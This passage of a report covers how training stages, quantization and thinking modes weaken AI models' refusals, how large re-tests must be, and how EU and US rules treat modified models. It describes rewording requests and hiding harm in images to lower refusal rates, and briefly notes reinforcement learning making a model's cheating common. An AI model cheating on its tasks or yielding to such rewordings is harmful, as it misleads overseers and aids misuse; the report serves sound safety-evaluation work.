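DPO then made both branches less safe. In the Instruct branch, the rise in the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was about ten prompts and could be chance. But the rise on AILuminate was about four standard errors, and the increase on SORRY-Bench was also large when scored with the benchmark's own judge. Reinforcement learning reversed most or all of the rise in the Think branch but made no clear difference in the Instruct branch. A developer who compared only the finished Instruct model with the base would see a large improvement and miss that the SFT checkpoint's unsafe rate on AILuminate was half the finished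 model's. The audit didn't measure over-refusal, so the SFT checkpoint may also have refused more harmless requests.

The Think branch was less safe than the Instruct branch at every stage, including SFT. The final gap was 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench (95% interval 1.2 to 6.2) and 5.6 on AILuminate (3.7 to 7.5). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the branches also differed in training data, objectives and the maximum length of test replies (12,000 tokens for Think, 1,024 for Instruct). Switching the reasoning trace on and off in Qwen3 better isolates the trace's effect.

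The RL-Zero checkpoints never had the SFT stage that taught the other branches to refuse, so they show what reinforcement learning does to a base model. The effect depends heavily on the training task. Training on mathematics lowered the unsafe rate by 3.9 points on SORRY-Bench and raised it by 3.8 on AILuminate, while general training raised it by 17 to 24 points. The low rates after instruction-following training are harder to explain, because that model may have learned to refuse, or it may have satisfied the form of a request without giving useful help. Counting its refusals would show which explanation is right.

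### Alike after SFT, different after DPO

A good test result after one stage doesn't predict how much damage the next stage will do. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an early checkpoint of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model and trained each on 500 million tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web text, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts. All six then went through the same SFT, which included some refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 general preference pairs.

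After SFT, the web and safety versions differed by only about one point in refusal, instruction following and general ability. For each version *c*, the researchers then measured the refusal lost in the next stage,

$$E(c) = R(\text{after SFT}) - R(\text{after DPO}),$$

where *R* is the share of harmful requests refused. The table gives averages over three training seeds, in percentage points.

| Test | Refusal lost, web text | Refusal lost, safety text |
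|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The safety version refused no more often at the start but kept more of its refusals. The same thing happened when the researchers replaced DPO with GRPO training on finding greatest common divisors, a task both versions learned equally well. The safety text protected refusals only when it came last in pretraining.

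Lu and colleagues counted refusals by searching the start of each reply for ten phrases, but a separate classifier agreed on 97 to 99% of replies and found a similar gap. Scale is the bigger limitation. The 500 million tokens were about 1% of the model's earlier training, and the effect nearly vanished when that share fell to a few hundredths of a percent. In a larger model, brief training on safety text would probably have little effect. A full midtraining stage might have more, since Olmo 3's is close to 2% of its pretraining.

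The choice of test also matters. The same DPO run lowered the web version's refusal rate by 12 points on AdvBench and 52 on XSTest, so a developer who re-tested only on AdvBench would have missed most of the drop.

Training statistics can't replace a re-test either. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to teach a small Brazilian-Portuguese model to refuse. In one, the model learned to rank refusals above harmful answers almost perfectly on the training pairs, but when it wrote its own replies, it refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

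### Whether losses add up

If two upgrades each cost a model 5 points of refusal, together they might cost 10 points, or more, or less. To find out, a tester needs four versions of the model: the original, one with each upgrade alone, and one with both. With unsafe rates *U*, the interaction is

$$I = U_{AB} - U_A - U_B + U_0.$$

The interaction between two changes is zero if their losses simply add. Complete tests for it appear to be very rare. Latif and colleagues ran half of one when they tested their two larger Qwen3 models at 4 bits with thinking on and off. Without the same pair of runs at full precision, nobody can tell whether quantization changed the effect of thinking.

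The picture tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues come closer. Qwen3.5-9B and its thinking variant both refused nearly all harmful text requests. Moving the harm from the text into a picture lowered the ordinary version's refusal rate by about 6 percentage points. If the effects of thinking and of using pictures simply added together, the thinking variant would have refused about 92% of the picture requests, but it refused only 50.8%.

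Part of that excess could come from the percentage scale, since a model that refuses nearly everything has little room to show a small weakness. Adding the losses in log-odds allows for this and predicts about 79%, still well above the actual rate. That estimate is rough, because a few replies change the odds a lot when rates are near 100%. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and the second change moved the harmful content into a picture instead of adding an ability. Still, the result is a clear reason not to test each upgrade alone and add up the results.

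Stages can also cancel each other's effects, as DPO and reinforcement learning did in Olmo 3's Think branch, or magnify them. In the *Countdown-Code* experiments, distillation introduced a small amount of cheating, and reinforcement learning then made it common. Six optional upgrades allow 64 combinations, too many to test in practice, but a developer usually releases only a few of them.

### How many prompts a re-test needs

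Let *d* be the share of labels that change between two versions of a model and δ the paired shift. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain. The number of prompts it needs is about

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{d} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2},$$

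where *z*<sub>α/2</sub> is 1.96 for a 5% significance level and *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. If 10% of labels change, detecting a 5-point shift takes about 310 prompts.

| Shift to detect | 5% of labels change | 10% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Impossible | 76 | 155 |
| 5 points | 155 | 310 | 630 |
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
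| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,850 | 15,700 |

Kaya's quantized models give realistic values for *d*: 3 to 10% at 8 bits and roughly double that at 4 bits. Random sampling changed even more labels. The right-hand column is therefore safer to use for a 4-bit build.

Many popular tests are too small to detect modest losses. If 10% of labels change, SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts can detect a shift of about 4 points, and AILuminate's 1,200 public prompts can detect about 2.6. AgentHarm has 44 public tasks, so only four or five labels would change. Even if there were five changes, all five would go in the same direction by chance one time in 16.

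With thinking on, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 showed a 1.7-point rise that was not statistically significant because the test had too few prompts. The confidence interval implies that about 12% of labels changed. At that rate, reliably detecting a 1.7-point shift would have taken about 3,200 prompts, roughly twice as many as the test had.

A serious loss in one area can also have little effect on the overall rate. SORRY-Bench has 44 categories with ten prompts each. If a model went from refusing every prompt in one category to refusing none, its overall unsafe rate would rise by only 2.3 percentage points, which is too little to detect reliably with 440 prompts. A developer most worried about weapons needs several hundred prompts about weapons.

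To test whether refusals survived, Kaya checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely within 5 points of zero, because a nonsignificant result doesn't show that they did. If 10% of labels change and the true shift is zero, about 340 prompts give an 80% chance of passing this check. A 2-point margin requires about 2,140 prompts for the same chance.

Testing after each stage further increases the number of prompts needed, because every test adds another chance of a false alarm. If five stages are each tested at a 5% significance level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. A 1% level keeps that chance below 5%, but detecting a 5-point shift then takes about 460 prompts per stage.

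Testing one reply per prompt can give opposite results in repeated runs, even when the settings match. Latif and colleagues twice compared their GRPO-trained model with its starting model this way, using the lowest-randomness setting. The trained model's unsafe rate was 3.0 points higher in one run and 5.5 points lower in the other. For their main result, they therefore averaged eight replies to each of 200 prompts.

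These tests are small compared with training. Latif and colleagues' repair of VibeThinker used 90,000 training replies, so a 2,000-prompt test would be about 2% of that size. The prompt counts above are only for measuring the unsafe rate, and over-refusal and abstention each need their own set of prompts.

### The case for testing only the final product

Nobody uses the intermediate checkpoints, later stages can reverse an earlier decline in refusals or honesty, and a good result after one stage doesn't predict the result after the next. A developer who can run only 2,000 prompts might therefore use them all in one final test that can detect a 2-point shift, rather than split them among six tests that can each detect only shifts of 5 points or more.

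However, a final test can't show which stage weakened the model's refusals or honesty, so a developer without earlier results may have to repeat several stages to find out. Some remedies also work only at a particular stage. For example, developers who add unanswerable problems to preserve abstention have to do so during reinforcement learning.

Many models also don't have a single final version, because people run the same weights with thinking on or off, with or without tools, and at different precisions. Temperature, which controls how random the output is, affects safety results too. The Instruct SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 had an unsafe rate of 3.0 to 4.1% on SORRY-Bench at temperatures up to 1.0, but 8.3% at 1.3. At 1.6, the benchmark's judge found that the model fulfilled no requests, because its output had become nonsense.

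Re-testing with only plainly worded requests can rank two models differently than testing with reworded ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled 13.1% of plainly worded SORRY-Bench requests, as scored by the benchmark's own judge, compared with 38.5% for VibeThinker-3B. Latif and colleagues then reworded the requests in 20 styles. In the style that each model complied with most often, Qwen fulfilled 91.5% and VibeThinker 58.8%.

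The unsafe rate also depends on how missing answers are counted. VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%.

The most sensible compromise is to run a few hundred prompts after each training stage, to catch large losses while they are easy to trace, and about 2,000 on each configuration that users will receive. The quantization experiments showed that quality scores can't replace either test.

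### The European code of practice

The European Union's rules come closest to naming the upgrades that call for a new test. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the underlying rules on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

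The code's safety chapter, available in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The people who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Signatories agree to two levels of testing. They run lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points they choose. These points can depend on the time since the last test, the stage of development, the amount of computation or the tools available to the model. They run a full assessment before release and again whenever they have reasonable grounds to think that the original case for the model's safety no longer holds.

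The chapter's examples of such grounds include material changes through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". Those words cover reasoning training, agent training, new tools and longer reasoning traces. A developer that deliberately makes such a change has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change, but doesn't have to repeat parts of the old assessment that still apply.

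Under the chapter, one model can have many versions, including versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, and the assessment generally includes the widely used ones. The chapter doesn't mention quantization, but a popular 4-bit build from the original developer would seem to count.

Smaller copies may qualify for lighter treatment, however. A developer can classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed if three conditions hold:

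- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the risk.
- The model scores no higher on short tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

Such a model doesn't need outside evaluators or a published summary of its assessment. Most distilled and quantized copies would pass the ability tests, because they are usually weaker than the original. But their refusals can weaken even when their abilities stay the same or decline. Only the third condition covers this, and a developer who hasn't tested a copy's refusals may know of no difference. The published evidence on quantization and distillation arguably makes weaker refusals foreseeable, which would oblige the developer to test for them.

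Full assessments have to meet higher standards than the lighter tests. Developers must test the model with the tools and software it will have when deployed, and check whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. The chapter lists statistical power among the signs of a sound test and gives at least 20 working days as a suitable period for most evaluations.

These rules concern very large harms. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, but a slight increase in how often a model helps with insults or petty fraud would hardly qualify. The chapter lists a tendency to make things up as one possible source of systemic risk, but does not require a new test for that tendency alone.

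### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

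The basic report covers matters such as the release date, intended uses, and whether the model produces text, images or other output, but it contains no test results. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A rise in ordinary unsafe answers or a fall in abstention wouldn't be enough to count as a catastrophic risk.

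The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model qualifies. A company could therefore base its threshold on gains in ability, and a quantized copy with weaker refusals might never reach it.

New York's RAISE Act now covers fewer distilled models than an earlier version did. The New York State Senate's text of the 2025 bill counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The version the governor signed in December 2025 included distilled models only if their computation cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

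In March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that replaces those provisions. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new definition depends on the amount of training computation, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A small student model would probably fall below the threshold, however large its teacher was.

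The amended act also requires a report for a substantially modified model. As in California, large developers define in their frameworks what counts as a substantial modification, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

### What developers test in practice

Both states leave the threshold to developers, so the wording of each company's framework matters a lot. METR, which evaluates AI models, offers a template for the framework that the European code requires. The template has separate sections for "safely derived models" and for reassessment after material changes, so a company that adopts it has to decide which derived models can rely on the original model's tests.

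California lets developers put the required information in a system card, but the card doesn't always describe the product as users receive it. In 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some tests without their products' extra safeguards or standard instructions. Testing this way makes models easier to compare, but it can't show whether a change to the safeguards or instructions has made the product less safe.

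As outside testers, Latif and colleagues measured unsafe rates of 2.5 to 5.5% for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 as served to developers, but they had no permanent record of the exact versions behind those names. If one of the rates changes in a later test, nobody will be able to tell whether the company changed the model or the tester changed something else. Paired testing needs a fixed version identifier and continued access to the old version.

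With open models, someone other than the developer may make the upgrade. Kaya points out that third parties often make 4-bit copies with a single command. New York's amended act doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models. Many of the copies that people run on their own computers therefore have different weights from those in the published safety tests, and no one has a duty under that act to test them.
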